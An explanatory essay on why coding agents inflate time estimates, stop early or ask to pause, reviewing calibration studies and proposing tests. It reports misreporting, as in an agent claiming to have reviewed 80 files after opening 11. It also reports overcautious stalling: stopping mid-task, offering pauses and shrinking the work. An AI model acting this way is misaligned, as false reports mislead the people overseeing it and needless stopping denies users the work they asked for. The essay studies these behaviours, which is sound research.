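# When AI agents say a task will take months or that they need to pause: real limits or habits learned from people

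## What do coding agents say about their limits, and what would make it true?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A person describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works on it with little supervision for anywhere from a few minutes to many hours. As it works, it sometimes comments on limits, such as how long the job will take, whether it would be wise to pause, or whether it has done enough for one session. These comments sound much like a programmer talking to a colleague, but how accurately they describe the agent is an open question.

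The most familiar of these claims is the inflated time estimate. In *It'll Take About 2-3 Weeks*, Alex describes asking a coding agent how long it would take to build a paginated endpoint (a web address that returns a long list of records one page at a time) with a test. The agent answered two to three weeks and finished in 43 minutes. It then wrote, unprompted, a retrospective that began "this took longer than expected". The post promotes a product for recording agents' estimates, so the anecdote also serves as marketing.

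Other agents stop before the work is finished. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a third-hand case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. It supplied a full report and said it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, describes a more innocent case from his own experience. He set an agent a long task at bedtime, and two minutes later it stopped to ask what to name a git branch (a separate line of changes to the code), then sat idle until morning.

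Of these behaviours, claims to need a pause or time to reflect are the least documented. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, relays complaints that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 broke off in the middle of tasks to offer menus that included pausing. This account is second-hand, and offering a pause is different from claiming to need one. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the programmer benvanik (2026) describes a script that detected when Claude Code was trying to stop and told it to carry on. The script's log, which Claude wrote up from the user's data, includes "good stopping point" and, four times in two and a half weeks, excuses about the length of the session such as "continue in a new session". *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude told users to sleep, sometimes at half past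 eight in the morning, but the supposed need for rest there is the user's. None of these sources provides a clear first-hand record of an agent writing that it must stop and think, which weakens any conclusion about that behaviour.

### How an agent runs

An agent's underlying model takes in text and produces the next token, a word or part of one. That token is added to the text, and the model produces another. Everything an agent does is generated this way, including editing a file and estimating that a task will take three weeks.

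Many current models generate text for their own use, called reasoning tokens, before they answer, and their later output can depend on it. For example, a model that has listed three possible causes of a bug can use that list when it chooses a fix. Claude Code normally keeps this text in the conversation history, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, so the model can use its earlier reasons for an edit on later turns.

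The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and memory. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The harness runs in a loop, sending the model its own standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the history so far. The model writes back a message or a request to use a tool, such as one to run the tests. The harness then runs the tests, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. One message and the response to it make a turn. Lynch uses "agent" only for the software and "model" for the part that generates text, while *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses "agent" for the model inside its harness. The wider sense is more useful here because a forecast or a stop can come from either the model or the harness.

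The agent's loop normally ends when the model writes a reply that doesn't request another tool, and the harness treats that reply as final. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a developer documentation page, labels this ending "end_turn" and distinguishes it from hitting a token limit. So an agent can stop without having run out of tokens or any other resource.

An agent can, however, run out of room in its context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Alex puts it at two hundred thousand to a million for current models. When a long job outgrows the window, the harness has to drop older material or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a version of this in the Village, a project in which agents pursue goals and talk in a chat. After 40 actions,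 an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, and the next session starts from the updated version. In such a setting, an agent that writes "I should record my progress before this session ends" is describing its situation correctly.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that a language model can infer time only from its context, such as from a timestamp in a log or a command that prints the hour. While the harness waits for a test suite to finish, the model receives no tokens for the wait unless the harness adds some.

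Developers train models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, which includes many examples of people estimating projects, asking for more time and signing off for the night. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant or agent by showing it examples of good conduct, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever earned a high score. The model can pick up a habit of speech in pretraining, and post-training can strengthen it, suppress it or make it appear in new situations.

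### Real limits and learned displays

A *real limit* is a property of the model or its deployment that constrains the work regardless of what the model says about it. The context window is the clearest example, since text that does not fit cannot influence the next token. A *learned display* is talk of a limit or need that comes from training on what people say and does not depend on the system having that limit or need. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez this kind of explanation for the bedtime messages, saying that Claude has read an enormous amount about people needing sleep at night and repeats what people write in similar situations.

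There are at least three problems with treating these as the only two options and sorting each remark into one of them.

All of an agent's phrases come from training, including the true ones, so a statement can be learned and still be true. "I am running out of room" is a human idiom, but an agent with two thousand tokens left would be right to use it. A statement is a display if the agent would have produced it without the limit, and nobody can tell that from the wording.

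An agent may also say it needs two weeks to build a feature, which may be a sensible estimate for a human developer but is badly wrong for the agent. The estimate still carries information about the size of the job.

The third problem is that learned habits can have real effects. Suppose training has left a model inclined to stop after an hour's worth of text. The work does stop, so in one sense the inclination constrains it. But benvanik's script blocked stops and inserted a message that told the agent to continue. If one sentence is enough to restart the work, and the work then goes well, the agent had not run out of capacity. A sentence would not fix a full context window. Habits of this sort matter a good deal to anyone who leaves an agent running overnight, but a two-way choice between real limits and learned habits doesn't account for them.

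### Five explanations

A less cramped list has five entries.

1. **An accurate report of a limit.** Some harnesses cap the number of tool uses, and Alex gives twenty-five per session as an example. An agent that has made twenty-four and writes that it can make one more is simply correct.

2. **A real limit, misreported.** The limit exists, but the statement gets its size, its nearness or its nature wrong. An agent may wrap up as though its context window were nearly full when most of it is free, which engineers call context anxiety. Leo Derikiants, co-founder of the laboratory Mind Simulation Lab, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the bedtime messages could arise this way, with a filling window encouraging phrases such as "good night". He offered it as a possibility that only Anthropic could confirm.

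3. **A human-time estimate given as the agent's own.** On the forum of Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, a user in the thread *Implementation timeline accuracy* tells of receiving such a forecast and replying that the agent was an AI developer and should try again. It answered: "I was estimating for a human developer." It then gave a figure in minutes and finished in half that time. The admission fits the explanation neatly, though an agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. And the second forecast was still too high by a factor of two, so an error remained after the change of subject.

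4. **A habit strengthened in post-training.** Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured longer answers, that longer answers cost more, and that developers then push the other way and ask for concision. If they push too far, the model does less than the user asked. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* proposes a different route to the same result: the model infers that whatever grades its work will check only superficially, sets itself an easy test and quits once it passes. AI Productivity guesses that the offers to pause come from training Claude to confirm before it takes significant actions. These are hypotheses about training runs that outsiders cannot inspect.

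5. **An effect of the harness or prompt.** Anthropic's documentation describes a small and very clean case. If a developer's software always inserts text straight after a tool's result, Claude may pick up the pattern and end its turn with an empty reply, leaving room for the text it has come to expect. No limit is involved, and no talk of one. On a larger scale, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. The company lists forgetfulness and repetition among the results of the bug. It does not mention early stopping, so the episode establishes only that a harness can alter conduct that users put down to the model.

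Several of these explanations can hold at once, because some describe how a statement relates to the facts (accurate report, misreport, borrowed human time) and others describe where the statement, or the stop that goes with it, may come from (post-training, the harness). For example, an agent might quote a developer's schedule because it learned the figure in pretraining, stop because post-training rewarded short runs, and do both only when the system prompt asks for a plan with phases.

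### Five tests

An agent's forecasts are informative only if they vary with how long its jobs take. To test this, one can collect forecasts for jobs of very different lengths and compare each with the agent's natural runtime, meaning how long it works on the job when given neither a duration nor a time limit. Forecasts can track runtime without being accurate. If they are ten times the runtime on every job, the user can divide by ten. But an agent that answers "ninety minutes" to everything gives the user no information, even when a job does take ninety minutes. With *f* for the forecast and *t* for the runtime, one can fit the line log *f* = *a* + *b* log *t* across many jobs. A slope *b* near 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and *a* is then the logarithm of the constant factor by which they are off. A slope near 0 means that forecasts barely change with the length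 of the job.

*Does behaviour change when only the believed limit changes?* "Believed" here means what the text in the context window indicates, without implying inner conviction. An experimenter could leave the window at its true size and display a false token count. If the agent then stops early, the displayed number caused the stop. The reverse experiment, changing the real limit and leaving the display alone, is equally necessary. In *Claude Code in a Crunch*, subaud (2026) tried something related with deadlines on three tasks, after noticing that Claude Code behaved differently once a prompt mentioned a demo the next morning. However, a deadline also conveys what the user wants, so an agent that hurries in response is simply doing as the user wishes.

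Changing whom the question names can help show whether an agent's time estimate is for itself or for a person. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) uses "you" in a prompt about how long a task will take, and "YOU (the AI)" in a prompt about which of two tasks will take longer. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes varying the subject among the agent itself, another AI agent and a human expert. If a question that names nobody gets the same estimate as one about a developer, and a question about the AI gets a much smaller one, then the original estimate was very probably for human time. If all three estimates agree, the test hasn't settled much, because the model may fail to separate the two subjects or may have one stock answer for every job.

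Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether the behaviour follows the model into another harness by running Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 inside Codex and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside Claude Code, on the same 34 tasks as in their usual harnesses. If a model keeps the behaviour after the swap, that suggests it comes from training; if the behaviour disappears, that suggests it comes from the original harness. However, a swap changes many things at once, including the instructions, the tools and how the history is trimmed, and a model may behave oddly in a harness because its training never included that one.

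If a habit disappears in a later model while the context window, harness and instructions stay the same, it was never necessary for systems of that kind. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the bedtime messages a "character tic" and hoped to fix them in future models, which suggests he thought training could remove them. A habit that persists is harder to interpret, because successive models share much of their training text. Changes in instructions can also confuse the comparison. Anthropic introduced its 25-word instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7 and withdrew it four days later, so anyone comparing old and new models during that time was also comparing different instructions.

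### One invented case

Suppose an agent is moving a web shop from one payment library to another, across 30 files. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the harness displays the number of tokens used but never the size of the window. After fourteen minutes, the agent has finished 12 files and the display reads 60,000. The agent then stops and writes: "The remaining files will take about two more days, and this session is getting long. I'll pause here and return with a fresh perspective." When the user types "continue", the agent finishes the other 18 files in twenty minutes.

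To test whether the agent's statements track its limits, the experimenters ask it to forecast how long similar jobs with 6, 30 and 90 files will take. It forecasts two, three and four days, then finishes in 7, 34 and 102 minutes. The runtime grows almost fifteenfold while the forecast doubles, so the forecast tracks the job only weakly. The agent's remark about a long session tracks the job better, appearing near 60,000 tokens on the larger jobs and never on the smallest, which ends at 30,000. But when the experimenters switch to a version of the same model with a million-token context window, the remark still appears near 60,000. It therefore tracks the tokens used rather than the space left in the window, which is the only one of the two that could have constrained the work.

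Next they change the displayed count. The agent stops after four files when the display shows three times the true count, and finishes without stopping when it shows a third of the true count. The context window is the same in both runs, so the stop depends on the displayed number. Context windows do fill up, but this one was not close to full, so the limit was misreported.

Then they ask how long a developer would need for the last 18 files, and the agent estimates two days. When they ask how long the program itself will need, it estimates three hours. The true figure is 20 minutes, so the original estimate of two working days, or 960 minutes, was 48 times too high, and the estimate for the program is 9 times too high. Asking about the program reduced the error by a factor of about five, which means that using human timescales explains only part of the error.

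In a second harness, which has no token display, the same model still estimates two days but no longer stops. A different company's model works through all 30 files in the first harness with the display on. So the stop depends on both the display and how the original model responds to it. A year later, the model's successor also finishes the task with the same window, harness and instructions, but still estimates two days. Stopping at 60,000 tokens was therefore a habit that training could remove, while the inflated time estimate has persisted through at least one round of retraining.

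The tests account for the agent's stop, but they barely address its claim to need a "fresh perspective". "Two days" refers to a duration and "a long session" to a count of tokens, but it is unclear what a need for perspective refers to. It could be the number of reasoning tokens the model writes before its next edit, whether the old history is still in the context window when work resumes, or the hours between stopping and resuming, during which the model computes nothing for this job. An experimenter would have to vary these separately and see which of them improves the work before the claim could be judged false.

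## How wrong are agents' time estimates, and whose time do they describe?

Most complaints about agents' time estimates describe an agent that estimates weeks in a plan and then finishes the same day. The web endpoint that an agent estimated would take two to three weeks and then built in 43 minutes is typical. Other programmers describe an agent that estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature and took one day, and another that estimated six to eight hours for a phase of coding and took about ten minutes.

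Reports like these show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common or how large the error is, since few people post about an estimate that turned out right. The programmers also didn't repeat or reword the question to see whether the agent's estimate changed. Their times measure different things, too. The ten minutes are the agent's runtime, while the one day for the chatbot covers a whole project, including the hours a person spent reading the code, trying it out and asking for changes. Four weeks is twenty working days, so that estimate was at most 20 times the project time. The estimate of six to eight hours was 36 to 48 times the runtime.

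### Jobs that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi tested under controlled conditions how well four models predict the time they need for a job. Each model received 68 jobs, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. The jobs included summaries, haikus, logic puzzles and programs ranging from "hello world" to a regular-expression engine (a tool that searches text for patterns). Before each job, the model estimated how long it would need, and Garikaparthi then timed its reply.

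The median ratio of forecast to actual duration was 6.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 for its older model GPT-4o. The other two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small open models that Garikaparthi ran locally. They tended to underestimate, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, and their forecasts had no reliable relation to how long a job took. The paper's summary reports that language models in general overestimate by four to seven times, but that range fits only GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

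Some of the overestimation may come from the prompt, which gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as sample answers. If a model copied "30 seconds" for a five-second task, its estimate would be six times the actual time.

Changing how much a model reasons gives better evidence that its forecasts weren't about its own processing. GPT-5's median forecast was 7.8 times the actual duration at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra reasoning tokens, which made the jobs take longer and so brought the actual durations closer to the forecasts. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59. A model that could anticipate its own reasoning would have raised its forecast to match.

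After GPT-5 received feedback on how far off it had been on one job, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five jobs to 2.3 times on the next five. The comparison is loose because the two sets of jobs were different, and individual forecasts were still wrong by factors of two to four. But the drop suggests that much of the error was in the overall scale of the estimates.

A model's time estimates can be on the wrong scale and still show which of two jobs will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs the models were almost always right, but one job often took two to four times as long as the other, and a rule of thumb such as "code takes longer than summaries" was enough to pick the longer one. So Garikaparthi assembled 26 harder pairs. In eleven of them, the job labelled harder finished sooner. Writing a small cache, labelled hard, took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle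 labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the longer job in only two of the eleven pairs, and the other three models did so in about half.

Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Several of the pairs differ by less than a second. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and if all four models tested were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that low is about one in eight.

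Garikaparthi also tried six longer jobs with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, after forecasting 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o overestimated the duration more than tenfold on two jobs that it ended within 12 seconds. On the other four, its forecasts were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual duration. Those four runs all ended between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks more like a time limit than finished work, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o forecasts.

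### Jobs that take minutes or hours

People mostly use coding agents for longer work than this. The AgentTime benchmark, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering exam questions, software engineering, office work on a computer, web research and automated machine-learning research. They tested three agents at their maximum reasoning setting: Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

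Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the agent the text of a task, asked "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requested a number of minutes. In a separate session, they measured the agent's natural runtime on the same task with a timer outside its sandbox. They separated the sessions because making a forecast might change how long the agent works.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median natural runtime | Typical miss, either direction | Typical overestimate |
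|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | about 3 times |

The last two columns differ because errors in opposite directions cancel in only one of them. If an agent forecasts double the runtime on one task and half on the next, its typical miss is a factor of two, but on average it doesn't overestimate. Fable 5.1 is fairly close to this. Its forecasts are often far off but only slightly more likely to be too high than too low, while Sol's are consistently too high.

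Overestimating runtime by 1.3 or even 3 times is a much smaller error than those in the anecdotes, such as estimating two weeks for a task that takes 43 minutes. The agents are less accurate than people, but not wildly so. According to the blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, about 66% of developers' estimates for tasks of a few hours fall within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% within a factor of four. The agents also tend to overestimate, while people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

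The figures apply to agents as their companies served them in 2026. If OpenAI moved Sol to hardware that generated text twice as fast, its runs would get shorter, and the same forecasts would be less accurate even though the model hadn't changed.

### When a constant guess looks accurate

The slope *b* in log(forecast) = *a* + *b* log(runtime) shows whether an agent can tell a long job from a short one, which an average error does not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this slope the compression exponent. When *b* is 0, every job gets the same forecast, and when it is 1, forecasts are proportional to runtimes. Between those values, forecasts vary proportionally less than runtimes. If *b* is 0.5, for example, a job that takes 100 times as long gets a forecast only ten times as long.

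An agent that answers "90 minutes" for every task can still look accurate on some of them. Its forecast is only 6% too high if it works for 85 minutes, but five times the actual time if it works for 18.

In an early study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the program from scratch without internet access. Each model had to write a time forecast as its first line of output before starting work. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. By the usual measures, Opus was far better calibrated, with 64% of its forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime, against 1% for GPT-5.5. But this was because both models guessed roughly an hour and a half, and Opus happened to work for about that long. Their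 compression exponents were almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.19, and when Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

On the full set of 222 tasks the exponents were much higher, at 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, and forecasts grew almost in proportion to runtimes. Newer models may explain part of this, but the choice of tasks probably matters too. AgentTime includes both multiple-choice questions and research projects that take hours, so an agent can get an exponent near 1 just by knowing which kind of job it has been given, whereas ProgramBench tasks are all of one kind and the agent has to tell one rebuilding job from another. Similarly, on Garikaparthi's pairs, models were almost perfect when the jobs differed widely and near chance when they didn't. The published exponents pool all 18 benchmarks, so they don't show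 whether Fable 5.1 could rank a dozen similar programming tasks by how long each would take it.

Two further results suggest that agents base their forecasts more on a general impression of the task than on anticipating how the run will go. In a second ProgramBench study, with Opus 5 and Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let the agents read the documentation before forecasting, and then also let them try the program. The forecasts did not become consistently more accurate, and Sol's got longer with each addition. The project's preliminary post, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, compared forecasts for the same tasks in different harnesses. Fable's forecasts in Claude Code and Codex differed by no more than about 20%, even though the harness can change the work considerably. Sol, for example, took about two and a half times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

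The preliminary post reported larger errors than the later paper, with forecasts about 3 times too high for Fable 5 and 7 times too high for Sol. Neither text explains the difference. The paper used Fable 5.1 instead of Fable 5, which may account for Fable's improvement, but both used Sol. The mix of tasks also changed. Short exam questions made up 78 of the post's 235 tasks and 52 of the paper's 222, and the post's forecasts were least accurate on short tasks. The larger share of short tasks would raise the post's figures, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. With Sol's exponent of 0.89, making a task ten times shorter raises the overestimate by only about 30%. Changes to the other tasks, or in how fast OpenAI was serving Sol, could account for the rest, but nobody has checked.

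### "Months" as somebody else's time

To find out whose time the forecasts describe, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models had only the text of the task and could not use tools. As a control, the researchers changed the wording in some sessions but kept the meaning the same. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by around 10%, and estimates for "a human expert" were within 3% of those for "a skilled human professional".

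Changing whose time the models estimated had a much larger effect. On average, Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models expected another AI agent to be slightly slower than themselves. Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but on the longest tasks their estimates for a human were about ten times as long as those for themselves. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which the agent operates a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, both models expected human experts to be faster than themselves.

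The most extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast compiler for the Lua programming language. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, which is 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a human.

So the models do distinguish their own time from a person's, at least when the question makes them choose. "Two weeks" or "three months" in an agent's plan is therefore probably an unlabeled estimate of how long a person would take. Two weeks of eight-hour workdays is 4,800 minutes, over 110 times the 43 minutes that the agent spent on its endpoint. If that agent had been forecasting its own runtime and had overestimated as much as Sol did, it would have said about two hours. The measured errors in self-forecasts are all far too small to explain an estimate of two weeks, but estimates for people easily reach that length.

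The forecast prompt asked for minutes, while an agent writing a plan can choose its own unit. The LuaJIT estimates for a human still ran to six figures in minutes, so the unit alone doesn't keep a model's answers small. A more serious gap is that the experiment never asked for an estimate without specifying who would do the work. Users usually ask for plans without specifying this, and the agent adds durations without saying whose time they describe. The case that these durations are unlabelled human time therefore rests on their size and on admissions like the one a Replit user received, that the agent had been "estimating for a human developer".

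Another interpretation is that the agent's estimate of months is reasonable because it covers a whole project, including work that no coding agent can speed up. Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database and the agent's plan allows three weeks. The agent might write the code in twenty minutes, but a second engineer still has to review it, the security team has to approve it, and the company may only allow such changes on the first Sunday of the month. Three weeks could then be about right for the project, since the twenty minutes covers only the coding.

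A prompt from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, shows how to test whether an agent's time estimate mostly describes coordination or human labour. Epoch AI had models estimate how long an engineer would have needed for finished pieces of code, and told them to leave out delays in code review, waiting for automated tests, meetings and other process overhead. The same instruction could be added to a request for a plan. If an estimate of three weeks then fell to a few hours, most of the three weeks was coordination. If it stayed above a week and fell sharply only when the prompt said an agent would write the code, most of it was human labour. Epoch AI wanted only the labour, so it had no reason to run this comparison.

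Human labour seems the better explanation for the cases people complain about. The user who asked for a paginated endpoint with a test wanted a small piece of code, and nothing in the story suggests that a review board was involved. Plans also tend to attach durations to individual coding steps, such as a week for a set of endpoints. But a plan for a large organisation could easily include both labour and review time, and the agent is unlikely to have kept them separate.

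### Why human time is worth estimating

An estimate of how long a developer would need for a job is useful even if no developer will do it. It gives people a rough size for the job in a unit they understand and lets them judge how much the agent has saved them. Some researchers now rely on models for these estimates.

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper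 limit on how much more productive the staff had become, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

METR's ratio also helps put the anecdotes in context. A correct estimate of how long a task would take a person can be dozens or hundreds of times the agent's runtime but only a few times the hours the user spends, because the user has to explain the job, answer questions and check the result.

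METR checked GPT-5's accuracy against only 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated 8 more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones on average, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Nobody repeated the work without AI and timed it, so the check doesn't show how close either set of estimates is to the actual times. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* makes the same criticism of papers that score models against human estimates instead of actual times. It adds that public data on software tasks contain far more estimates than recorded durations, so models have had little chance to learn the difference.

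GPT-5's figure was higher than the person's in most of the 34 cases. A month in an agent's plan may therefore describe a person's time rather than the agent's, and be too long even for a person.

Epoch AI applied a version of METR's method to 7,524 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted) in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how long each would take a person. The models agreed closely on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. They agreed less on the number of hours, and on the median request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI warns that METR's validation doesn't carry over to these figures, because the models saw code changes instead of full transcripts. A model's estimate of human time looks fairly dependable for deciding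 which of two features is the bigger job, but much less so for predicting how many hours either would take.

### Resource budgets show the opposite bias

Agents may overestimate minutes, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that they underestimate other resources they will use up. They recorded five models working without a budget in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a multi-step search task, real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn except the last to ask the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

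In the first three settings, the models estimated tokens. In the warehouse, they estimated money, storage space and weeks, though these were simulated weeks, unrelated to how long the model ran. In all twenty combinations of model and setting, more of the estimated ranges were too low than too high. In a separate pilot on two of the tasks, the models estimated their total tokens before starting, which is closer to the estimates in AgentTime. These estimates were also mostly too low. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

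In a reply to a reader under *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the post's author said that BAGEN had reached opposite conclusions about budgets. Both sets of results can be true, because an agent can underestimate the tokens a task needs while overestimating the minutes. Suppose a job takes 60,000 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens a second, so the job takes ten minutes if nothing else adds time. A forecast of 40,000 tokens would be a third too low, and a forecast of 15 minutes would be 50% too high. Together, the forecasts imply a speed of about 44 tokens a second. An agent that underestimated its speed could make both errors, and the post says agents tend to underestimate how fast they generate text. However, no study has yet collected both forecasts for the same run, so this is only a possible explanation.

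The contrast fits the idea that human timescales inflate agents' time estimates. Developers often write about how many days a feature took but almost never about how many tokens it took, so a model has few human figures to draw on when it estimates tokens. But BAGEN also used different models and shorter tasks than AgentTime, and it included failed runs, in which a stuck model keeps using tokens long after a successful run would have ended. Any of these differences could contribute to the underestimates.

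BAGEN also has some evidence that training can improve such forecasts, though what the models learned was mostly specific to one kind of task. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its remaining budget in Sokoban as a range. The share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%. In later experiments with several small models, the trained estimator kept only 17 to 36% of its score when moved to a different task.

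### Do inflated estimates shrink the work?

A wrong time estimate in a plan matters mainly because the agent may act on it. Once the agent has written "phase two: two weeks", that text is in its context window and can influence what it does next. A colleague facing two more weeks of work would sensibly check before starting, or leave it for another day. An agent that follows the same pattern would interrupt its user over a job that takes ten minutes.

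Programmers describe agents that behave this way. In one account, the agent completes the first phase in four minutes, then says the second will take one to two weeks and asks whether to proceed. In another, it decides that properly restructuring some code is out of scope for the session and patches a single spot instead. If the size of the estimate drives these decisions, larger jobs will be affected most, because they have the widest gap between the time a human would need and the agent's runtime.

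The evidence that long time estimates lead agents to ask first or propose smaller changes is almost entirely anecdotal, and the anecdotes have other possible explanations. The agent may have learned in post-training to ask before making large changes, in which case it would have asked without any estimate. It may prefer a small patch because a small patch is less likely to break something. It may also give a long estimate and propose a modest change because it treats the job as big, without either causing the other.

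AgentTime can't settle the question because its agents forecast in one session and worked in another. All three agents have the same median forecast, so whichever works for the shortest time will tend to have the largest overestimate. As expected, Sol has both the shortest runs and the largest overestimate.

BAGEN offers a partial counterexample. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Lin and colleagues simulated stopping each run the first time a model judged the task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These models erred toward continuing, but they were estimating tokens, not time, and were assessing a recorded run rather than deciding what to do next.

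A direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give an agent the same request and half-finished plan many times, with the remaining phase estimated at two weeks in some runs and twenty minutes in others. If the agent takes on less of the remaining work when the estimate is two weeks, the estimate itself affects how much it does. If it does the same amount either way, something else explains the small proposals.

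An inflated estimate can also lead users to ask for less. A user who sees "three weeks" next to an optional feature may well drop it, even if the agent would have built it that afternoon.

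## Can an agent tell how long it has worked, or work for a set time?

Current agents can usually say how long they worked if the record of the job contains some clock readings, but they vary greatly in whether they can work for a set time, such as an hour. Both should be easier than forecasting how long a job will take, which anyone can get wrong because the work hasn't happened yet.

### No internal clock

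The tokens a model reads and writes don't record how much time passes between them. A model can tell from their order that tests ran after an edit, but not whether the gap was half a second or a weekend.

Counting tokens would work as a clock if every token took the same time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as *T* = *n* × *v*, where *T* is the elapsed time, *n* the number of tokens and *v* the seconds per token. The time per token is fairly steady while a model generates text, but the model computes nothing while it waits for input, so it has no tokens to count. The length of the input is a poor guide to the wait, because a user may spend ten minutes writing one sentence or paste in a whole document in a second.

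A model cannot look up its speed, *v*, even for its own output. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service with network delays, and 20 on a home graphics card running a compressed version of the model. Some companies also sell the same model at more than one speed. Training could teach a model its typical speed, but not how busy the server is at a given moment.

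An agent's elapsed time also includes the time its tools take, and this share varies a great deal. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54 to 73% of the wall-clock time, depending on the model. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that thinking and generation took more than 80% of the time on ProgramBench. If an agent estimated its elapsed time from its exact speed and a full token count but ignored its tools, the true time would be at most 1.25 times its estimate on ProgramBench and could be 3.7 times its estimate in the other study.

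### What an agent can go on instead

Most agents have plenty of indirect evidence of how much time has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found some in every transcript they examined. Test tools print lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", file listings and git logs carry dates, and the agent's own earlier remarks may mention a duration. An agent that lists its files at the start and again at the end can subtract one time from the other. In Claude Code and Codex, it can also run a command that prints the current time. Each reading gives the time only at that moment, so an agent that reasons for ten minutes between readings can't detect that those minutes have passed until it checks again.

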